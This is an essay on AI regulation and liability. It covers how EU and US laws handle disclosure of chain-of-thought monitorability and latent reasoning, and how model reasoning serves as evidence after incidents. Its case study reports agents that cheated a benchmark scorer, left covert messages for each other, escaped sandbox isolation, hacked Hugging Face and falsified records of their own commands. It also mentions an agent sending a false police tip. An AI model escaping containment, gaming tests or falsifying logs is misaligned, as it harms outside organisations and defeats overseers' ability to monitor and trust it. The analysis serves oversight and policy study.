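A bank could still voluntarily apply the guidance's principles to its language model by assessing whether the design is sound, comparing outputs with real outcomes and continuing to monitor performance. Where a theoretical account of a model is impractical, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. They acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still expect the bank to develop an understanding of the vendor's model and check its performance. Like most of the AI Act's duties, these principles mainly concern how well a model works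 and where its limits are.

Comparing outputs with outcomes leaves a serious gap in lending because it doesn't reveal wrongful refusals. If the bank approves 900 of 1,000 applications, it will eventually learn which of the 900 borrowers failed to repay, but not whether the 100 people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejected half of those 100 could still look accurate. To find those errors, the bank would need to reassess some refusals by hand, or change details such as the address and run the applications through the model again.

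## What frontier developers must disclose about their models

A bank that builds on a language model depends on the developer for most of what it knows about the model. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to disclose information, regardless of how customers use the models. None of these laws prohibits latent reasoning. A developer that adopted it would probably have to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU rules, but might never have to tell the public.

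### Which developers the laws cover

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to all providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes most of its duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

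A common estimate of the computation used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token takes about 9 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, which is above the EU threshold and just below California's. If its developer ran the middle half of the layers three times throughout training, the computation would double to 1.8 × 10^26 operations and California's law would apply too, even though it doesn't mention looped layers.

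### Architecture in 20 words

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give some information to companies that build on their models. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain at a minimum, including the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the reasons for key design choices. Free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

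A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and a company may show that it complies with the Act in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta declined.

The Code's transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, where the entry on architecture reads: "A general description of the model architecture, e.g. a transformer architecture." The recommended length is 20 words. A developer could truthfully write "a transformer" for either an ordinary model or a looped one. The same answer for a model that reasons in continuous thoughts would omit its most important feature, but would be as specific as the form's own example.

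A second entry covers design specifications, with their rationale and assumptions, "to provide basic insight into how the model was designed". The recommended length is 100 words. A developer whose model uses continuous thoughts would find it hard to complete this entry honestly without mentioning them, but only the authorities can see the entry.

The bank would receive the 20-word answer without asking, but the AI Office must request any entry it wants and state the legal basis and purpose of the request. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) also lets companies like the bank request further information they need to understand a model's limitations or meet their own legal duties. The developer normally has 14 days to reply and can still protect its trade secrets. The bank could ask how often the model's written reasoning leaves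 out something that changed its answer. The answer would help its loan officers more than a description of the architecture.

### What the safety chapter says about reasoning

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and refers to written reasoning in several places.

| Passage | Wording | Purpose |
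|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | "hidden chains-of-thought" | An example of what a developer could monitor after release |
| Measure 3.5 | Chains of thought, "if available" | Access for independent external evaluators |
| Measure 5.1 | "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" | An example of a fault that filtering the training data might prevent |
| Measure 5.1 | "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" | An example of an emerging safeguard |
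| Measure 7.5 | "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" | An example of what to report to the AI Office |
| Glossary | Reasoning traces that are "legible by evaluators" | One way to show that a test result is accurate |
| Appendix 3.4 | Activations and chains of thought, "as appropriate" | Access for the teams that test the model |

Most of these passages are only examples. Signatories do commit to giving external evaluators the chain of thought after release, but only "if available". A developer whose model reasons in activations would have no chain of thought to give. The teams that test the model could ask for its activations instead.

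Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, although that work may not have been an evaluation under the Code.

The chapter also lets developers skip some external testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A developer can use this exemption only if it knows of no difference between the models, including in their architecture, that could materially increase the risk. This would be much harder to claim after a switch to latent reasoning.

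### Does the Code make monitorability reporting compulsory?

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to test monitorability and publish the results in system cards. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) claims that under the Code, developers file these results with the AI Office. This is partly right, but the article cites the wrong evidence.

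Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report for each model. The Next Web points out that this report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Five samples would reveal very little about monitorability. Even if all five contained misbehaviour, a monitor that misses 30 per cent of cases would still have a 17 per cent chance (0.7^5) of catching all five.

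Under Measure 7.5, the Model Report must explain whether the model materially changes the systemic risks. Examples of such changes include a less legible chain of thought and a novel architecture that materially improves capability or efficiency. A developer that adopted continuous thoughts because they worked better might have to report them on both grounds.

No measure specifies a monitorability test or sets a minimum score, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. Suppose a model has a g-mean² score of 0.80 on a monitorability test, and each of the next five models scores 10 per cent lower than the one before. The developer might consider each drop too small to report, even though the last of them would score 0.47.

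Read literally, the example's phrase "less legible" would also exclude a model that writes clear sentences but leaves out more of its reasoning than before. The passage as a whole, however, concerns any information relevant to whether safeguards work, and the Code's instruction that signatories interpret it in light of its purpose favours this broader reading.

A developer that relies on reading the chain of thought has a clearer duty under the Code, which in effect requires it to file monitorability results. If its argument that the risks are acceptable depends on a safeguard, Appendix 3.3 requires it to test how well the safeguard works, including when someone tries to defeat it, and to consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective. The Model Report must contain the results and describe the safeguard's limitations. A developer that has given up on monitoring the chain of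 thought can leave out monitorability results, but it must then explain what else keeps the risks acceptable.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late, but must send an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the information under Measure 7.5, so the developer can't wait for the full report to disclose that reasoning has become less legible. For its most capable models, a developer normally sends an update at least every six months. The report also describes, at a high level, the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months, so the AI Office might learn about latent reasoning before it reaches a product.

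The public may learn much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Unlike a system card, which researchers, journalists and customers can read, a Model Report may have no readers outside the AI Office.

OpenAI signed the whole Code, so if it considered the drop in Astra's monitorability material, the AI Office should have had that information when the model reached the EU market. Outsiders can't check whether it did. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined to tell journalists which model versions were available in the EU.

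### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Developers have had to comply with these rules since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

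The AI Office can also fine a company for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the Office asked directly whether a model reasons outside text, a company that replied only that the model is a transformer could risk a fine.

The Commission first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to providers. Makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that these questions covered security, independent external testing and monitoring after release. The questions on external testing could have included access to chains of thought, but the Commission has not said that it asked about legibility.

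In October, the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Neither account mentions a fine or a recall.

It is unclear how far the AI Office's powers extend to unreleased models. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the powers apply during testing.

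Developers often use new models internally before they sell them, so a company could have a model with latent reasoning write its software for months before a Model Report was due. The AI Office could ask about the model during those months, but it would first need reason to suspect that the model existed.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. The report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and types of output, and summarizes the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not require the report to describe the model's architecture or how legible its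 reasoning is.

A developer could still have to disclose a change because of promises in its own framework. Suppose the framework states that a monitor reads every agent's chain of thought. If the developer adopted continuous thoughts, it would have to revise the framework and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer whose framework promised only "appropriate monitoring" would have nothing to revise, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

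SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could not tell the public that reading its model's reasoning keeps the model under control if its own tests had shown otherwise. But it could stay silent on the subject. It can also remove trade secrets from what it publishes if it explains in general terms what it removed and why.

Unlike the EU's Model Report, one of California's duties applies before a model is released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. If latent reasoning made an internal model harder to control, the state might learn of it from these summaries, but only if the company's assessment covered the problem.

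Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Finding such a case often depends on reading what the model wrote. Suppose two companies each have ten of these incidents in a year. The first reads its model's reasoning and discovers eight, while the second can see only actions and discovers three. The second company reports fewer incidents, so it may look safer to the state. It also misses no deadline, because the 15 days start when a company discovers an incident.

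New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, the same as California's maximum per violation. The deadline is shorter than California's, which would help the state respond to incidents but would not help companies discover them.

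Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor comparing a company's practice with its published framework would notice if the framework relied on reading reasoning that the model no longer wrote. If the framework never mentioned written reasoning, the auditor might have no reason to report that the model had stopped producing it.

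### Who would learn about latent reasoning

Suppose a large developer replaces most of its next model's written reasoning with continuous thoughts and says no more about it than the law requires.

| Rules | Who would learn of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, developer follows the Code | The AI Office, if the change is material; business customers, if the 20-word description mentions it | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
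| AI Act, developer has not signed | The AI Office | When it requests the documentation |
| California, SB 53 | The public, if the framework relied on reading the chain of thought; the Office of Emergency Services, if an assessment of internal use covers it | Within 30 days of a change to the framework; usually every three months for internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public, if the published framework covers it | From January 2027 |
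| Illinois, SB 315 | The public, if the published framework covers it; an independent auditor, if it affects compliance | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |

In the United States, a developer with a vaguely worded framework could probably make the change without telling anyone. In the EU, a signatory that kept the change from the AI Office would break its commitments under the Code. The bank might find out only when the reasoning summaries its loan officers used became shorter or disappeared.

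### How much companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The largest frontier developers were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release.

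The researchers had revised the indicators since the previous edition, so part of the fall may reflect harder questions. The index also came out just before SB 53 took effect and eight months before the AI Office could impose fines, so it can't show whether these laws have made companies more open.

The total score is also a poor guide to whether a company discloses what an overseer needs. A company could score 95 without publishing a single monitorability result. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the index's ten indicators on training data let people compare companies but leave it unclear what each disclosure is supposed to achieve.

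OpenAI published far more about Astra's monitorability than SB 53 required, but little about its architecture. As a result, outsiders knew that monitorability had dropped but lacked the details that might have explained why.

### Does disclosure change anything?

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training-data transparency often fail for three reasons, and all three could apply to disclosures about reasoning. One of the critics, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code's transparency chapter.

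Disclosure laws often require information that doesn't serve their stated purpose. A summary of the training data, for instance, may not let someone check whether a developer used their personal information. Knowing that a model is "a transformer" doesn't help anyone judge whether a monitor would catch it misbehaving. The monitor's error rates would help, but none of the laws explicitly requires developers to publish them.

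Disclosures are also hard to verify. Nobody can tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data, and an outsider with only the answers would struggle to prove that a model loops. The AI Office is better placed because it can demand access to the model itself, but Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that it still needs more resources and technical expertise.

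Finally, people may not act on what they learn. A loan applicant, for example, is unlikely to choose a bank based on the safety framework of the company that supplies its model. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 disclosure policies, which found that public disclosures were often ineffective or counterproductive, and research suggesting that most people find mandated disclosures neither understandable nor useful.

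The best defense of these disclosures is that, unlike food labels, they are meant for regulators and business customers. The applicant doesn't need to read a Model Report if the AI Office does, because the Office can order changes or take the model off the market. A bank can also refuse to buy a model if the developer won't answer its questions. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, called requests for training-data summaries "a necessary first step" and said that information requests alone would not enforce the Act.

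The Astra episode supports both sides. OpenAI's figures gave researchers something concrete to argue about, but the company still released the model. SB 53 would not have stopped that release, because it sets no minimum level of monitorability. The AI Office could in principle restrict a model whose loss of legibility created a serious systemic risk, but it has not said how much loss would create such a risk.

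Shen and colleagues suggest requiring more detailed disclosure or developing technical methods that can verify a claim while revealing less. The second option might suit developers that want to keep their architecture secret. An independent laboratory could run a monitor on the model and publish only its catch rate and false alarm rate. A regulator or a bank would learn more about oversight from those rates than from a 20-word description of the design.

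## Investigating incidents and assigning legal responsibility

After an AI agent causes harm, an investigator has to establish what it did, in what order and why. System records can often show the actions and their order, but the same action can have different causes. If the bank's agent sent an applicant's statements to an outside company, it might have misread the bank's instructions or followed instructions on a malicious web page, and each would need a different fix. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore treats chains of thought as evidence alongside records of tool use.

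In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' raw reasoning, so the case shows what access to such reasoning adds to an investigation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

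Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving each other messages in an internal service meant for installing software. They then exploited security flaws to reach the internet, found login credentials exposed there, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

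Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the outside investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, all including the raw chain of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

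The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so they could have scored full marks by submitting the flags.

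### What the reasoning added

OpenAI's technical report reconstructs the break-in mainly from actions and system records. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that it contains "essentially no verbatim model reasoning" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). The report still gives a detailed sequence of events, so the investigation did not need chains of thought to establish what happened.

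The agents' messages to each other also survived. These messages were actions rather than private reasoning, and they revealed much of the agents' purpose. In one message on the board, an agent warned that capturing the flag was necessary but not sufficient. If the agents had exchanged activations instead of text, investigators would have lost this evidence too.

| Question | What actions and messages showed | What the chains of thought added |
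|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | The break-in, its order and its extent | Help in interpreting individual steps |
| Did they work together? | Yes, with assignments, shared files and vetoes | A wish to help "peers", even at a cost to their own task |
| Why attack Hugging Face? | Messages about cheating the scorer | 97 of 100 agents examined wanted access to the scorer or information about it |
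| Did they know it was out of scope? | Little direct evidence | Many wrote that it was, and continued |
| Did they consider alerting a person? | No agent in the transcripts did so | Only three to six considered it |
| Whom were they trying to deceive? | Some falsified records of their own actions | The target was the automated scorer |

The last row matters most for assigning blame. Agents had developed a way to run one command while the transcript recorded another, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such falsified entries. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". An investigator with only the action logs could reasonably have concluded that the agents were trying to hide what they had done. But when the agents reasoned about altering transcripts, it was always to fool the scorer. They often planned ways around automated security checks,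 but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to hide from people.

In this incident, the agents' written reasoning was more reliable than the rest of the record. The falsified entries were records of actions, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did not seem interested in manipulating their chains of thought. Henry (2026) objects in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that a monitor of written reasoning reads something the agents were already trying to edit, which is true of the transcripts as a whole but apparently not of the reasoning in them.

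The findings about the agents' motives are less certain than those about their actions. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not have time to carefully check its classification of the 100 agents' motives. They also could not run the internal model themselves to test whether an agent would still join the attack if one detail of its situation changed. Henry points out that neither report mentions any attempt to read the model's activations.

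Readers of the published report see even less than the investigators did. OpenAI could remove non-public information and, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report. The investigators acknowledged that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

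### Does unreadable reasoning undermine accountability?

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems in exchange for more capability. It lists the Hugging Face attack among several incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department and another in which Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked multiple companies.

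The argument is persuasive for investigations, since much of what is known about the agents' motives came from their reasoning. In court, its strength depends on what the claimant has to prove.

### Negligence and foreseeability

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that a negligence claim in UK law requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and loss. If an AI agent caused the harm, the claimant first has to know whose agent it was. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that a court cannot assess negligence until it has identified the AI that acted and tied it to a person. OpenAI's system records provided this information for the Hugging Face attack. Identification would have been harder if agents from several companies had worked together.

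Whether a company took reasonable care depends mostly on what its staff knew and did. OpenAI's report describes several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal software service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not know how significant the message board was.

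A claimant could use all of this without quoting any model's reasoning. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Legible reasoning matters more when the alleged failure is a lack of monitoring. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor was not running on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used its investigation to improve its monitoring of this type of behaviour, so the claim benefits from hindsight.

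American courts sometimes judge a missing precaution by a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which leaving it out is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a monitor costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 10 to 4 per cent. It prevents an expected loss of 0.06 × $50 million = $3 million a year, which is more than it costs, so a developer that didn't use it would look careless. If the model reasoned in its activations and the same monitor cut the chance only to 9 per cent, it would prevent an expected loss of $500,000, which is less than it costs, so leaving it out would be reasonable.

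Latent reasoning could therefore protect a developer from the claim that it should have read the model's reasoning. The claimant would instead have to argue that building or using a model nobody could monitor was careless. A court could accept that argument, but it would have to second-guess a design decision that also made the model more capable.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, this is hard to show in claims against users, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. Foreseeability should become easier to show as the risks become better known. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to test whether the general type of failure was foreseeable, rather than the exact sequence of events. Under that test, any developer that has read about the Hugging Face attack would struggle to argue that a similar attack was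 unforeseeable, whether or not its own model's reasoning was legible.

*Acting with AI* accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but says the harder problem of dividing fault among several parties remains. Chains of thought could help. If the bank's agent wrote that it was sending the statements out because the bank had told it to use any available checking service, investigators would suspect the bank's instructions. If it wrote that it was ignoring those instructions, they would suspect the developer instead. With latent reasoning, the two companies would have to rerun the agent with different instructions to find the cause, and the applicant would depend on their willingness to do so.

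*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using an AI system's own risk predictions as evidence of what was foreseeable. It compares them to manufacturers' internal documents, such as the cost-benefit analyses that courts used as evidence of what Ford knew about the Pinto's fuel system. The comparison is weak for reasoning that nobody had read. One agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but it wrote this during the attack, and no employee was reading its reasoning. An alarm from a monitor would be closer to an internal memo, because it would put staff on notice.

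### Defective products and strict liability

A design defect claim concerns the product's safety more than the company's state of mind. In many American states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Repeated tests can show how often a model behaves dangerously, even if nobody understands why. If the developer also has a version that writes out its reasoning, the claimant might present that version as the safer alternative.

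The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. A court can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. For the claims the directive covers, the company therefore bears some of the risk that unreadable reasoning makes a defect impossible to prove. However, the directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face or an applicant refused a loan. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also an internal prototype that OpenAI never sold.

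Strict liability directly challenges O'Keefe and Winter's argument. The law professor Gabriel Weil, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, discusses the rules on abnormally dangerous activities as one way to make AI developers bear the cost of the risks they create. Under such rules, a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant would not need to prove why the developer's agents broke in, only that they did and what damage they caused, and system records could show both.

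For strict liability to apply, a court would first have to accept that running such agents is abnormally dangerous, which it might for cyberattack tests but not for loan applications. The claimant would still have to trace the harm to a particular company's agents. Strict liability also allows people to be compensated without anyone explaining what went wrong. A developer that has to pay has a strong reason to find out, but may be unable to if the model's reasoning is latent.

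### Keeping and disclosing records

Chains of thought are probably subject to the same American disclosure rules as other company records. An engineer's blog post, *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off* (2026), points out that these rules have no exception for a model's debugging records. The opposing party in a lawsuit can obtain the text if it is relevant and producing it is proportionate to the case. The post argues that this should worry companies because an agent's transcript reads like a person weighing options, unlike an ordinary log of error codes.

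A company can reduce this risk long before any dispute. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) describes agent logs as designed records, because somebody decides in advance how much detail to record and how long to keep it. A company that keeps logs for 30 days instead of 400 will have less to hand over. American courts can penalise a party for losing electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, but that duty does not require a company to create records. A developer that moved to latent reasoning would have no chain of thought to keep, which its lawyers might see as an advantage.

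This supports O'Keefe and Winter, because under ordinary negligence law a company may be in a stronger position if it has less evidence about its own model. But records can also clear a company. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning suggested that they were not hiding from people, which would have been hard to believe from the falsified logs alone.

Saving activations instead would take far more storage. A model with 100 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces about 1.6 megabytes per token. A transcript of one million tokens would take up 1.6 terabytes, compared with about 4 megabytes for its text. For 1,300 such transcripts, the activations would take up roughly 2,100 terabytes and the text 5 gigabytes.

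Keeping the model's weights and the exact inputs, then recomputing the activations if a court asked for them, would cost less than storing the activations. This works only if experts can still run the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights and told the investigators that its own researchers could not query it either. That may have been sensible for security, but a court would need a secure way to give experts access to such a model.

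### Can a chain of thought show intent?

Some of the agents' reasoning reads like an admission of wrongdoing. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. If a human hacker had written this, it would be strong evidence that they broke in knowingly.

The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AI systems to follow the law, as it currently stands, to telling cows to follow it. The agents' remarks also don't show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. A court can infer a person's intent from what they write to a model. The law firm Blakes describes a case in which a court treated the chat logs of Krafton's chief executive as evidence of his strategy and bad faith. But those logs recorded his own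 plans, whereas a chain of thought is text that a model generated.

The text can still show something that resembles intent, in the form of a plan that precedes and predicts an action. One agent asked the others on the message board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent refused because it considered the email social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get access, and the first agent then dropped the idea. Without the text, investigators would have seen only that no email was sent. An example like this could help a court decide what kind of safeguard might have worked, even though it doesn't prove anyone's guilt.

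A chain of thought could also mislead a court. It may leave out what influenced the model, as the experiments with hints showed, and a vivid remark may persuade a jury more than it should. In over a thousand long transcripts, either side could find an agent that sounded ruthless or one that sounded conscientious. Even Wijk and colleagues were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. As with descriptions of activations, a judge should ask how much text the expert searched to find the remark.

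American evidence rules provide only a partial check. Hearsay rules apply to statements by persons, so they may not exclude a model's text. A party can authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process behind it gives accurate results. A party can fairly easily show that a log contains the chain of thought a model wrote, but showing that this text explains the model's behaviour is much harder. As of August, according to ComplexDiscovery, no court order had squarely tested the authentication of an agent's log.

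### Incident reports with less evidence

The deadlines in state laws are too short for a full investigation, even when the reasoning is legible. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, and both reports came out 38 days later, on 26 August. A report due in 72 hours or 15 days would mainly have described which systems the agents had reached. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first understood the attack primarily as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

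That later explanation would help a regulator prevent similar incidents, but the regulator may never get it under the state laws. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. In Europe, the reporting rules may not cover the internal model behind most of the attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

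The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind them. If a model's reasoning were latent, investigators would have to infer its motives from experiments. Such experiments are practical for a single loan application but would be far harder for 1,200 agents that influenced one another over five days, because a rerun could take a different course from the start.

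A developer might then have to report what its agents did and say that it did not know why. A state office that received two such reports could not tell whether one developer had set an impossible task and the other had trained a model to deceive people. The first developer could fix its test in an afternoon, but the second might have to withdraw its model.

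## Commitments and proposals to keep reasoning legible

No law in force requires a developer to keep its models' reasoning legible. A loan officer or investigator who needs that reasoning depends on whether the developer chose earlier, often for other reasons, to keep it legible. Developers have made some promises about legibility, and researchers want to back them with published scores, outside checks or legal limits.

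### What companies have promised

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a brief titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in January 2026. It recommends that developers publish monitorability tests and avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It also recommends that they prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial problems, at least until interpretability gives similar insight, and that they treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

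Two of the four norms begin with "all else equal", and the brief adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. All else is rarely equal with latent reasoning, because a company would adopt it for better performance. The brief's example is an easy case, a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It gives no advice on a large gain in capability that slightly reduces legibility.

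The news about Astra showed how much room the norm leaves for disagreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exist in the AI industry". But the brief doesn't set a red line, and OpenAI could reasonably say that it had followed the recommendation, because a model with a few loops still needs written reasoning for long problems.

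OpenAI made a firmer promise in Astra's system card, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not name the limit, so it could look at its next model's results before deciding whether they were acceptable. It would also judge whether its own new evidence was good enough to use the exception.

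Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote weaker statements from the other two leading developers. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models but that its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The company may let outsiders read raw reasoning when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about a model's architecture if the details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, and warns about leaks. Either company could honour its statement about access and still replace written reasoning with continuous thoughts.

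### The White House accord and a standards body

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes a promise of internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models. Independent auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

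Neither account mentions chains of thought, architecture or monitorability, though the quoted promises could still involve all three. An auditor checking whether a model works as intended has good reason to read its reasoning, for instance to see whether it failed a test on purpose. But the reported terms don't entitle the auditor to the raw text.

In early December, the companies agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

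The roadmap would be a natural place for OpenAI to state its limit, but a company could also devote its roadmap to network security and omit reasoning. Duball reports no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment.

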